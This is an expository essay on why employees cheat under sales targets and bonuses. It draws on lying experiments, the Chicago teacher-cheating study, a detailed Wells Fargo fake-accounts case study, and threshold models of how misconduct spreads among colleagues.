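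The model can also be used to calculate the correlation between colleagues when employers offer different incentives, like the two banks with different quotas. If half of all employers offer a gain of $250 and half offer $800, the overall cheating rate p is 47.5%. The correlation r between two colleagues is the variance in the cheating rate between employers divided by p(1 − p), which is about 0.30, or thirty times the 0.01 in the earlier example of 100,000 employees.

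The even spread of moral costs is made up, and the shares depend heavily on it. If half of the workforce would never cheat for money and the other half had moral costs spread as before, the shares would be 10% and 37.5%. Moral costs may also depend on what other people do, in which case misconduct that began with a common cause would then spread from person to person.

Even under a single pay scheme, some employees gain more from a false sale than others. Many employers pay a bonus for reaching a threshold, such as a monthly quota or a tier in Wells Fargo's pay plan. Gibbons notes that under such a scheme a worker's incentive changes from day to day with the total so far. Someone who has already passed the quota gains nothing from another sale, real or false, but someone who is one sale short near the deadline can earn the whole bonus with one forgery. Skill and luck determine who is in that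 position. If every branch has the same month-end deadline, false sales will bunch together just before it, even in branches that have no contact with each other.

### Students who fell one word short

A laboratory experiment has produced most of these patterns on a small scale. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 undergraduates to make as many words as they could from seven letters in one minute, for seven rounds with new letters each time. They told some students only to do their best. They gave others a goal of nine words a round, which about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

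The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and recorded for each round whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so that comparing the two would seem impossible. But each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, so the researchers could match the papers without learning anyone's name.

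| Instructions | Students | Overstated at least once | Overstated after making exactly eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds |
| Goal of nine words and $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds |

In the two goal groups, students who overstated their output had made about 7.5 words on average in the rounds they lied about, compared with 5 in the rounds where they admitted missing the goal. This fits the idea that people cheat most when they are just short of the goal. A simple calculation of gain and penalty does not explain the pattern, because the $2 was the same for a student with two words as for one with eight, and neither seemed to have any chance of getting caught. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people can justify a small lie to themselves more easily than a large one. In the threshold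 model, this means the moral cost rises with the size of the lie. The paid group's behavior supports this, since students could have pocketed money without claiming to have earned it, and only one did, taking a single extra dollar.

The most direct evidence for the first premise is that students who shared a goal made errors mostly in one direction. Careless students sometimes understated their results, reporting that they had missed the target when they had met it. Among students who were only doing their best, understatements were about as common as overstatements, relative to the opportunities for each. In both goal groups, overstatements were significantly more common. The students in the paid group met the target in 24% of rounds and claimed to have met it in 33%. Age, sex, first language and the students' own ratings of their commitment to the goal did not predict who would overstate.

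The evidence that a goal increases lying without a monetary reward is weaker. Ten of 44 students with an unpaid goal lied, compared with six of 57 with no goal. The tests were one-sided, and this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), so it would not have been significant at the 5% level in a conventional two-sided test. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not significant. The strongest result is that a goal with a reward led to more lying than no goal.

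### How much lying people leave undone

Even in the paid group, about 70% of the students never overstated, although they had good reason to think they would get away with it. Many other studies have found similar restraint. In the most common kind, people roll a die in private and report the number, usually earning more for higher reports. The researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they know what the average would be if everyone were honest.

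Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of roughly this design, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the payments ran from $1 to $6, a group that reported honestly would average $3.50, a group that always claimed the highest payment would average $6, and the typical group would average about $4.10.

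This result comes from many laboratories, which matters because journals have retracted some well-known studies of dishonesty over fabricated data. The word experiment deserves less weight because it is a single study, in which 32 students overstated their results. Researchers also still disagree about when people lie. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments that used dice, coins, number puzzles and messages between players, describes the earlier findings as partly unclear and even contradictory.

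This restraint is good evidence that people have moral reservations about lying, since these experiments involve no penalty and anyone without such reservations would report the highest number. It also gives some support to the third premise, that the total stays small. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest could protect less against misreporting at work, where an honest figure may look like poor performance and an inflated one may look normal.

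In the same meta-analysis, people remained about as honest when the payoffs were up to 500 times larger, which the threshold model does not easily explain. If moral costs were fixed sums of money, more people should have lied. Perhaps lying for a large sum feels worse than lying for a small one, in which case the moral cost rises with the gain and a higher bonus changes less than the model implies. But even the largest payoffs were far below a month's wages, and all were windfalls, so the experiments did not threaten anyone with losing something they already had.

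### Teachers whose schools were at risk

*Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives examples of what American teachers could gain or lose from test results around 2003. Some teachers in California could earn up to $25,000 in merit pay, and in other states a school's entire staff might have to reapply for their jobs after years of bad scores.

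In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago public schools using the test papers of pupils in grades three to seven. Their algorithm searched for two signs in the same classroom. One was an unexpected fluctuation in scores, such as a large gain that vanished the following year. The other was a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as an identical run of answers from pupils who otherwise had little in common. Either sign can occur innocently (a good teacher can produce a large gain, for example), but the two together are much harder to explain unless someone altered the papers.

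"Rotten Apples" (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because subtler help, such as a few extra minutes or a hint, leaves little trace in the answers. The schools later gave some classes a closely monitored retest, a stronger check than most studies of hidden misconduct have. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the paper's algorithm had flagged for suspected cheating.

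The frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and Jacob and Levitt warn in particular about rules with a sharp cutoff between passing and failing. According to the Chicago Reporter's account of an early version of the study, putting low-scoring schools on probation increased cheating, but making low-scoring pupils repeat a year did not. Probation threatens the staff, while repeating a year mainly threatens the pupil, so one would expect the opposite result if teachers had been cheating chiefly out of sympathy for their pupils. However, the early version estimated that cheating occurred in only about 2% of classrooms, less than half the later estimate, so its finer comparisons may not be reliable.

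A rate of 4–5% is low compared with the 30% of students who overstated for $2, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the algorithm could detect only flagrant cases, while the experimenters could detect every false claim. Altering a class's answer sheets is also much more serious than miscounting words, and the teachers were risking their careers. The Chicago figure is probably the better guide to how many employees will commit a serious offence under pressure. However, it doesn't show whether each teacher acted alone, since an administrator who altered the papers of several classes would be counted as several cheating classrooms.

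### From small sums to jobs

Lying to keep a job differs in several ways from a student lying for $2, and not all of these differences make cheating more likely. So even if almost a third of students will lie for $2, that doesn't show that nearly everyone will lie to keep a job.

Suppose a clerk would lose $9,000, or three months' pay, if dismissed, and missing a sales target carries a 10% chance of dismissal. If the clerk forges enough sales to meet the target, the only risk is a 1% chance of being caught and dismissed. Forging cuts the clerk's expected loss from $900 to $90, a net gain of $810. The threat of dismissal is a weak deterrent here because the clerk faces it either way. If missing the target made dismissal certain, honesty would be far riskier than forging, and only a penalty beyond losing the job, such as prosecution, could change that.

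With the moral costs assumed earlier, 81% of clerks would forge sales for $810. That figure is unreliable, because nobody knows the moral costs of forgery. Clerks may be more reluctant to forge sales than students are to cheat in an experiment, since forgery is a crime and a bank's customer is a more sympathetic victim than a researcher with a budget for payments. But a clerk with rent to pay has a better excuse than a student who cheats on a word puzzle. Work is also less private than the laboratory. Schweitzer and colleagues took great care to make their students feel anonymous, and they expect goals to affect honesty less where other people can see what an employee has done.

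Abeler and colleagues do, however, cite six studies in which conduct in experiments like the die roll correlated well with cheating outside the laboratory. This suggests that people who lie for small sums also tend to cheat elsewhere. Ranking staff by such behaviour could help an employer identify those most likely to cheat, but not predict how many will cheat after the target changes.

Employees also face the choice repeatedly. If each person's reluctance to cheat is fixed and the temptation is the same every week, the same 1% of the workforce might cheat all year. If reluctance varies from week to week with mood and circumstances, so that everyone has an independent 1% chance of cheating in any given week, about 41% will have cheated at least once by the end of the year. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* suggests that a series of high goals may also wear down people's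 self-control, which would raise the weekly chance. An employer who counts everyone who has ever cheated may therefore be counting a few habitual cheats or many people who each cheated once or twice. The dismissals at Wells Fargo could in principle reflect either.

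## Wells Fargo: thousands of employees and one sales target

Branch staff at Wells Fargo worked under daily sales targets for well over a decade, and thousands of them tried to meet those targets by inventing sales. Most of the evidence comes from three documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives the findings of the bank's independent directors, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the bank admitted a long list of facts to avoid a criminal trial. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) about Claudia Russ Anderson, the senior risk officer of the bank's retail division.

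All three accounts come from interested parties. The directors could blame executives who had already left, the bank made its admissions under threat of prosecution, and the OCC, which had supervised the bank throughout, acted as both accuser and judge. The accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether the misconduct declined after 2013.

### The target and the threat

Wells Fargo built its strategy around cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It regularly published a cross-sell ratio, the number of accounts and other products per household in its retail bank. The ratio was 6.16 at the end of 2013. Executives told investors that the ratio's growth proved the strategy was working, and some executives' pay depended partly on the ratio.

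The retail division, known as the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches. Its leaders raised the sales goals nearly every year until 2013 and divided them among the regions, which passed them down to branches and individual employees. The goals covered products such as checking accounts, savings accounts and debit cards. People in the division called the goals "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees could check their progress on a daily scorecard, and regular "Motivator" reports ranked results down to the district level.

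The bonuses were small. According to Wells Fargo's directors, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day in the first quarter of 2012 could receive $250 for the quarter. Eleven a day brought $500, and thirteen brought $800. A quarter has roughly 60 working days, so a banker averaging nine a day made about 540 sales and earned a bonus of less than 50 cents per sale. Going from nine a day to eleven took about 120 more sales and paid about $2 for each.

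The threat to people's jobs was probably a stronger motive. After 2010, employees who missed their goals risked a poor performance rating as well as losing the bonus, and many feared dismissal. Witnesses told the directors' lawyers that people were sometimes dismissed for missing goals, but the lawyers did not establish how often. In February 2015, Russ Anderson told OCC examiners that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals. The OCC found that she knew this was false, since she later testified that missed goals could contribute to a dismissal if they were not the main reason. Even if such dismissals were rare, clerks deciding whether to forge an account could only go by how likely dismissal seemed, and some managers phoned several times a day to ask about sales.

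The lawyers also read 1,341 files on employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over sales misconduct between 2008 and 2016. These employees often blamed pressure to meet goals and seldom mentioned bonuses. This is weak evidence on its own, because pressure is a more sympathetic excuse than greed and the lawyers did not choose the files at random. But the size of the bonuses makes the employees' explanation believable. The bonus and the threat both depended on the same count of sales, so they would have pushed employees in the same direction, as in the incentive model.

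### Many methods, one direction

The simplest method was to open an account in a customer's name and forge the signature. Employees also issued debit cards without permission and made up PINs for them, because the bank gave employees credit for online banking profiles, which required a PIN. They applied for credit cards in customers' names. They signed customers up for electronic bill payment and talked some into making a token payment, because the bank gave credit only if the service had been used to make a payment.

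At one time, bankers received credit for a new checking or savings account only if it held $100. Employees who had opened accounts without permission therefore had to fake the deposits too, a practice called simulated funding. Some moved $100 from the customer's existing account, received the credit and left the new account idle. Others deposited their own money and withdrew it later.

Employees also found ways to increase their sales without forgery. They told customers that certain products came only as a package, or delayed opening accounts that customers had asked for in December so that the sales would count in January. Some used relatives to add to their sales. Five members of one branch manager's family had 81 accounts between them, 24 of which belonged to a teenage daughter.

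Wells Fargo employees used many methods of sales misconduct, but nearly all of them raised the number of sales or made sales look better than they were. The bank's investigators sorted the misconduct into 13 categories, and the largest, selling a product without the customer's consent, made up only 39% of allegations between 2008 and early 2016. This variety doesn't satisfy the first premise of the diversity claim, which requires differences in direction rather than method. The figures cover only sales misconduct, so they cannot show how many employees were padding expenses or leaving early.

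The bank's own safeguards added to the variety of misconduct, because each new check gave thousands of employees something else to falsify. Employees had a reason to simulate funding only because the bank had started to require deposits. When the bank surveyed customers about service, some employees changed customers' phone numbers so that nobody could reach them. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 numbers. In its settlement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that millions of customer accounts carried a Wells Fargo email address, a false phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee.

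The misconduct was partly parallel and partly coordinated. Branch managers felt pressure to make sales but rarely said that anyone had told them to cheat. Their subordinates, however, often said that the branch manager had directed or taught the misconduct. Only nine of the 1,341 files contain an employee's accusation that a district manager, one level higher, explicitly directed it. This suggests that employees cheated together in many small groups, each largely independent of the others. The number of offenders therefore overstates the number of separate decisions to offend.

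Some of the misconduct also spread between branches. One manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as though they came automatically with an account. Senior executives helped spread aggressive selling by sending regional leaders to study the methods of the Arizona region, where managers taught staff to sell customers duplicate accounts.

### Counting people and accounts

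The best-known figures measure quite different things.

| Figure | Period | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees sent for investigation | 2011–2016 | over 23,000 | Allegation |
| Dismissals for sales offences affecting customers | 2011–2016 | over 5,300 | Employer's finding |
| Potentially unauthorised accounts | January 2013 to September 2016 | about 1.9 million | Consultant's estimate |

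The 5,300 figure leaves out thousands of employees who received lesser punishments or resigned before the bank finished investigating them, so it understates the number of offenders, and even the number the bank identified. But not all of the other 17,700 or so employees who came under investigation were guilty.

Executives in the Community Bank treated 1,000 dismissals a year as about 1% of staff, which implies roughly 100,000 employees. But turnover was at least 30% in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015, and reached 41% in the year to October 2012. At 30% a year, about 150,000 people would have joined over five years, so about 250,000 would have worked there during that time. The 5,300 dismissals equal about 5% of the jobs but about 2% of the people who held them, and the 23,000 investigations equal 23% of the jobs and about 9% of the people.

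The estimate of accounts comes from the consulting firm PwC and consists of about 1,019,000 accounts with signs of simulated funding, 644,000 credit cards, 183,000 bill-payment services and 73,000 lines of credit. PwC included accounts when it could not rule out that they were unauthorised. A customer who put $100 into a new savings account and then forgot about it could look the same as a victim of simulated funding, and Russ Anderson objected that the total probably included many such cases. The OCC thought the total was more likely too low, because it left out debit cards and several kinds of misconduct. Both objections may be correct, but the order of magnitude is fairly secure, because the bank has admitted that it opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016.

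These accounts hardly affected the published cross-sell ratio. Analysts working for the directors found that removing every suspect or unfunded account would have lowered it by at most 0.04 in any quarter, partly because the bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days. But executives boasted about the ratio's growth, which was only 0.11 in all of 2013. The bank admitted that 0.04 of that came from adding another product to the ratio, and the rest from accounts and products that nobody had used for at least a year.

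### What a dismissal rate of 1% can show

In November 2013, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on sales abuses at the bank, the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many employees were being dismissed for them. He was told about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's employees. Stumpf and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, thought this was good news because it seemed to mean that 99% of employees behaved properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the sales goals, found it "mind boggling" that the number was so low. When the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015, Stumpf cited the same 1% in an email arguing that the problem was not systemic.

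Wells Fargo's directors replied that the 1% included only employees the bank had caught, and that 1% a year adds up to more than 1% of the people who work there over time.

The first reply can be put as a formula. If a share p of employees offend in a year, and the bank catches and dismisses a share q of them, then

dismissal rate = p × q

A dismissal rate of 1% could mean that 1% of employees offend and the bank catches them all, that 10% offend and it catches one in ten, or that 20% offend and it catches one in twenty. If the bank dismissed the right people, the rate gives a minimum for p but no maximum.

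The OCC decision contains evidence about q. An oversight team in the Community Bank screened all but the most serious allegations. In 2014 it handled 10,964 and passed 693, about 6%, to the bank's investigators. When someone accused an employee of opening unauthorised checking or savings accounts, the team closed the case if signatures were missing from fewer than 15% of the employee's new accounts and no customer had complained. If signatures were missing from more than 40%, or from over 100 accounts, the team contacted up to five customers and generally needed three to confirm the misconduct. Suppose an employee had faked 30% of those accounts and every victim the team reached would confirm it. The team would then get at least three confirmations from five randomly chosen customers only about 16% of the time.

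The team also searched account records for simulated funding. From July 2014 it looked only at employees in the top 0.01% for suspicious transfers, and from April 2015 at those in the top 0.05%. These thresholds identified about four and then 18 people a month. Such a threshold picks out the same share of staff whether the typical banker fakes one account a month or twenty, so the number identified doesn't measure how common the practice is. The OCC estimated that such searches between 2013 and 2016 identified about 700 employees, with roughly 24,500 suspect accounts between them. That is about 2.4% of the accounts in which PwC found signs of simulated funding. The bank's overall detection rate was probably higher, since some offenders were found in other ways and some of the accounts PwC flagged were genuine.

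The thresholds also allow a rough estimate of how many employees were in a position to offend. If 18 people were 0.05% of those the team monitored, it monitored about 36,000 people. The earlier threshold implies about 40,000. If these were the employees who opened accounts, the 5,300 dismissals come to about one for every seven such jobs. Stumpf's 1% was a share of a much larger group, which included many people with little opportunity to forge an account.

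Russ Anderson defended the figure of 5,300 dismissals in another way. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she said that it came to less than one per branch per year, and that few sales organisations could do as well. This understates her case, since there was less than one per branch over the whole five years. But her argument has the same weakness as Stumpf's. American Banker notes that executives had taken steps that reduced the number of employees whose misconduct the bank flagged.

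Finding out how much the sales target mattered requires comparing places and periods in which the pressure differed. Even a perfect count of offenders would not show whether the cause was the target or a few bad employees. In the moral-cost model it is both, because the target determines how many employees cheat, starting with the least scrupulous.

### What changed with the target

Misconduct was concentrated in certain regions. Through 2013, California and Arizona had considerably more accounts per employee that showed signs of simulated funding than other states did. Among the bank's regions, Los Angeles and Orange County ranked first and Arizona third. All regions worked under the same sales model, but managers enforced it differently. Arizona's regional head moved the region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly by making several calls a day about results.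 In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each had to run between the lines to a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

This pattern suggests that pressure mattered, but local imitation could also have produced it, and the measures do not agree well. California had 28% of all allegations of sales misconduct from 2007 to 2016, but it was not an outlier per employee, though it was still among the top five states. Los Angeles also had a better funding rate than the bank as a whole after 2009. The funding rate is the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum, and a low rate suggests that people did not want the accounts. Los Angeles still had a better rate after analysts removed accounts with signs of simulated funding. A region can therefore have a relatively high funding rate and still have a serious problem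 with fraud.

Comparing the same branches at different times is more informative. In 2003 the bank introduced a campaign called Jump into January, which raised daily sales targets for one month. In every year from 2008, the funding rate was lower in January than in the average month. Contagion and selection can hardly explain this, because what employees have learned from colleagues and which employees work at the bank don't change every January and then change back. This pattern is the best evidence in the Wells Fargo case for a common cause. However, it concerns unwanted accounts, only some of which were forged, and customers may also have less money to deposit after Christmas.

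Longer trends fit the same explanation.

| Measure | Early level | Worst level | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding rate | about 90% (2005) | below 80% (2012) | over 95% (2016) |
| Allegations per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
| Dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |

Wells Fargo's workforce changed greatly between 2007 and 2013 as it absorbed Wachovia, another large bank. Even per employee, allegations nearly tripled, and dismissals and resignations quadrupled. Sales goals became harder to reach over these years. The bank lowered them modestly for 2013 and again for 2014, but most employees still could not meet them.

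But scrutiny increased at about the same time. The bank began searching for simulated funding in 2013, and the newspaper articles appeared late that year. Allegations depend on people's willingness to report, so publicity probably explains part of their peak. The funding rate does not depend on reporting, and it began to recover in 2013, the first year of lower goals. But by the end of that year the bank had made the rate a factor in bankers' pay, which gave them a reason to obtain deposits or fake them.

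PwC's retrospective estimate of simulated funding is more helpful for separating the two effects because it does not depend on who complained at the time. The number of suspect accounts peaked in the first quarter of 2012, before the bank lowered its goals, and reached a second, slightly lower peak in the third quarter of 2013. It then fell steadily until the data end in July 2015. The first cut in goals was evidently too small to prevent the second peak. The later decline began around the time of the newspaper articles, so scrutiny may have contributed more than the modest easing of goals. A large cut might have worked better, but the bank did not try one until 2016.

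The OCC rejected the view that misconduct had declined at all between 2013 and 2016. It noted that customer complaints and employee reports both rose in 2015, and that the oversight team's caseload grew in 2016. Yet judging by the PwC figures in the same decision, the kinds of misconduct that PwC counted seem to have fallen a lot. PwC counted about 331,000 potentially unauthorised accounts in 2015 and 171,000 in the first nine months of 2016. This leaves about 1.4 million for 2013 and 2014 together, or some 700,000 a year, so the number more than halved by 2015. Complaints could have risen because customers learned from the lawsuit what to look for. The OCC argued more convincingly that several hundred thousand suspect accounts a year were still far too many.

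Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals in October 2016 and, around the same time, began emailing customers whenever someone opened an account in their name. A fall in fake accounts after that date could be due to either change.

### Why the misconduct did not limit itself

Past fake sales made future ones more likely. The bank set each year's goals to produce growth over earlier sales, and according to the Department of Justice settlement, its leaders rarely considered how many of those sales were fraudulent. Regional managers complained at the time about the "junk" accounts in the baseline.

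Suppose that a branch's customers want 1,000 new products a year, and that each year's target is 5% above the previous year's sales. If the staff always meet the target, they need 50 fake sales in the first year. The next target is 5% above 1,050, so they need about 103 in the second year, 276 in the fifth and 629 in the tenth. If D is real demand, g is the growth rate and Fₜ is the number of fake sales in year t, then

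Fₜ₊₁ = (1 + g)Fₜ + gD

If the bank had left the fake sales out of the base, the branch would have needed only 50 every year. The real effect was weaker, because many employees missed their goals, and in later years the bank regularly lowered the goals partway through the year. But its direction was still the opposite of what the diversity claim predicts.

From 2012, some regional leaders regularly told Tolstedt and her staff that the goals were too high and encouraged misconduct. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast region, was among the most outspoken. Tolstedt's team thought that the regional leaders were bargaining for easier goals and that the West Coast was covering up poor management. When Stevens raised the matter with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to people outside the division. The cross-sell ratio may help explain Tolstedt's stubbornness; one executive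 wrote in 2012 that she was "backed up against the wall" because of it.

The objections had some effect. The bank lowered the goals slightly, replaced Jump into January with a milder campaign in 2013 and ended the Motivator rankings in 2014. The regional leaders' main proposal, which they had raised by August 2012, was to stop rewarding the sale of second checking accounts. However, Tolstedt did not agree even to a trial until 2016, and the bank abolished sales goals before the trial began.

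Ordinary employees objected too. The bank's ethics hotline passed on 4,261 reports of suspected sales misconduct to the oversight team in 2013 and 3,809 in 2014. Employees made these reports even though the sales culture gave them little reason to, which supports the fourth premise of the diversity claim, that colleagues who do not share a departure obstruct it. But the oversight team forwarded only a small fraction of the allegations it received, and a report about one colleague could at best remove that colleague, whose replacement would face the same sales target.

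High turnover made this easy to overlook. The bank dismissed about 1% of staff for sales misconduct each year, while at least 30% left overall, so these dismissals made up no more than about one departure in thirty. One witness said Tolstedt believed there would always be people willing to work in the branches. The bank's turnover was only somewhat higher than at other financial companies, though. In 2010 it was 33% among tellers, compared with 28% elsewhere, and 27% among personal bankers, compared with 23%.

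Specialist departments could also have intervened, since their staff did not have to meet sales goals. The human resources, legal and audit departments all had information about the misconduct, but they mostly dealt with individual cases or routine controls and did not put the evidence together. They also deferred to Tolstedt, whose division had been very profitable. The board knew even less. In May 2015 one of its committees asked for the total number of dismissals across the Community Bank and was given a presentation that mentioned 230. The board learned of the 5,300 dismissals only through the settlements of September 2016.

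Outsiders brought about those settlements. The *Los Angeles Times* published its articles in 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued in 2015. On September 8, 2016, the bank settled with the city, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator. Five days later it announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches. Executives had discussed the idea in 2012, and Stumpf had urged Tolstedt in the summer of 2015 to try managing without goals, but neither led to a change. The bank had fired a group of employees in Fort Collins, Colorado, for faking sales as early as 2002, so the misconduct lasted at least fourteen years.

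### Penalties and appeals

The 2016 settlements cost the bank $190 million. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve the federal criminal investigation and related civil cases, and the Department of Justice agreed not to prosecute if the bank kept to the agreement for three years. The bank had collected only millions of dollars in improper fees, but its market value fell by about $7.8 billion in three sharp drops after the 2016 settlements. These losses are relevant to the third premise, that the sum of employees' departures stays small. For years a bank of this size could easily absorb the direct cost of the fake accounts, but the loss grew enormously once the public knew how many there were.

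The directors took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. Tolstedt, the only executive to face criminal charges, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and was sentenced to probation with home confinement. The OCC brought cases against 11 former executives. Eight of them had paid a total of about $43.2 million by January 2025 (OCC, 2025), including $17.5 million from Stumpf.

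In the last three cases, the OCC eventually dropped most or all of the financial penalties it had imposed. In January 2025 it ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and banned her from banking. It also fined two former senior auditors, David Julian and Paul McLinko, $7 million and $1.5 million, as Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports. By April, under new leadership, the OCC (2025) had settled with the auditors for $100,000 and $50,000, and neither man admitted wrongdoing. Later that year it settled with Russ Anderson without any payment and lifted the ban, on condition that she show the order to the head of any bank that hires her.

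Russ Anderson regards the settlement as vindication, while the OCC maintains that the evidence fully supported its case. The two sides settled when a federal appeals court was about to hear her challenge, and the court dismissed the case on October 22, 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Anderson v. OCC* (2025). The court therefore never ruled on the OCC's findings, and the settlement does not show which side is right.

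## How misconduct spreads between colleagues

Wells Fargo's sales target applied to every branch, but employees who moved brought some of the methods of cheating with them. One manager, for example, brought a misleading way of presenting debit cards from the West Coast to the East. A clearer case is the brokerage Stratton Oakmont, many of whose financial advisers found jobs at other firms after it was expelled from the securities industry. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) reports that their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds. A shared incentive can explain why people at both firms wanted to cheat, but it hardly explains why they would take up a particular fraud just after someone who knew it arrived.

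The second premise of the diversity claim is that employees commit misconduct independently of one another. This is false if misconduct is contagious. How much that matters depends on how many further offences each offence causes and on whether differences between colleagues slow the spread.

### What an offender passes on

The most practical thing an offender can teach is a method, and employees who want to learn one depend on colleagues. The published version of the study, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), also titled *Is Fraud Contagious?*, suggests that advisers can learn from each other how profitable misconduct is, how to commit it and how to avoid detection. A newcomer at Wells Fargo might never have thought of simulated funding, but a colleague could quickly explain it.

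Employees also learn from colleagues how likely their employer is to catch misconduct. Suppose a clerk thinks the bank is equally likely to be strict, catching half of all forgers each quarter, or lax, catching 2%. The clerk therefore expects a 26% chance of detection per quarter. Then the clerk learns that a colleague has forged signatures for two quarters without consequences. A strict bank would have had a 25% chance of missing the colleague, and a lax one a 96% chance. The clerk should now think the bank is about 79% likely to be lax, which lowers the expected chance of detection to 12%.

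If the bank had caught the colleague in the first quarter, the clerk's estimate would have risen to 48%. So what employees learn from each other can help the employer, but only if they find out about the punishment. When a firm dismisses offenders quietly, their colleagues may notice only that somebody left.

An employee's sense of what is normal can change too. People who want to fit in may adopt a branch's habits, even ones not directly related to fraud. Dimmock and colleagues give intense competition and a lack of respect for clients as examples. In the model of moral costs, each offender would then slightly lower the minimum sum for which nearby colleagues would cheat.

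Competition with a colleague who cheats could spread misconduct or curb it. When managers rank staff by sales, an employee who fakes sales pushes honest colleagues down the list, and they can recover their places by faking sales too. They could also report the colleague. Their choice probably depends on whether anybody acts on such reports, which seldom happened at Wells Fargo.

How misconduct changes when employees leave or join depends partly on which of these influences is strongest. Employees still know a method after the colleague who taught it leaves, but the pressure from a cheating rival ends when the rival leaves. If people just conform to those around them, honest newcomers should reduce misconduct in a bad branch about as much as dishonest newcomers increase it in a good one.

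### Why variety can carry a cascade

Variety among employees can speed up the spread of misconduct, although it may also slow it, because an offender will soon meet colleagues who are harder to persuade. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how variety can speed the spread, using a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, which is safer to join when the crowd is larger, but the model applies to any yes-or-no decision whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many other people make the same choice.

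| Thresholds of 100 people | Average threshold | Number who act |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, but the person with threshold 1 now has threshold 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everyone has threshold 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One person has threshold 0 and the rest have threshold 1 | 0.99 | 100 |

In the first group, the person with threshold 0 acts without any example to follow. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. In the second group, the first person acts but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first group as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one demented troublemaker, although the groups differ only in one person's threshold.

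Everyone in the third group would act after seeing one other person do so, but nobody goes first, so nobody acts, even though these people are on average far readier to act than those in the first group. Misconduct spreads through the first group because its members' thresholds vary, so one person starts and others follow, each slightly more cautious than the last. A uniform group is still at risk, because a single newcomer with a threshold of 0 would set off everyone else at once, as in the last row.

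Variety can have this effect even when the thresholds don't form such a neat sequence. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people end up rioting. Just above that value, almost all of them do. As the standard deviation grows much larger, the number gradually falls back towards 50.

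Chance also affects how far misconduct spreads. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% will have one person who starts but nobody who follows. A bank that staffed its branches from such a population could find widespread fraud in some branches and almost none in others, even if their managers and targets were the same.

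Cascades of this kind are fragile. Granovetter simulated groups in which people gave more weight to their friends' actions than to strangers'. In most versions, the first group in the table then usually ended with one rioter instead of 100. In the model, everyone can also see what everyone else is doing, and nobody leaves after joining. Fraud is usually secret, and employers dismiss some offenders, so a complete cascade is less likely in an office than in a crowd.

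### The social multiplier

In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, every person who acts brings in exactly one more. Suppose instead that each offence leads directly to x further offences on average, and each of those leads to x more. If x is less than 1, the total number of offences that result from one original offence, including itself, is

1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x)

The social multiplier is the factor by which colleagues' influence on each other amplifies a change in misconduct. *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) derives it for large groups from a model in which each person's conduct depends partly on the average conduct of the others. If one person's conduct rises by x units when the average for the others rises by one unit, the multiplier is 1/(1 − x) for x below 1. It is 1.11 if x is 0.1, 2 if x is 0.5, and 10 if x is 0.9. If x is 1 or more,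 the multiplier has no limit, and misconduct spreads until everyone who can be persuaded has joined in.

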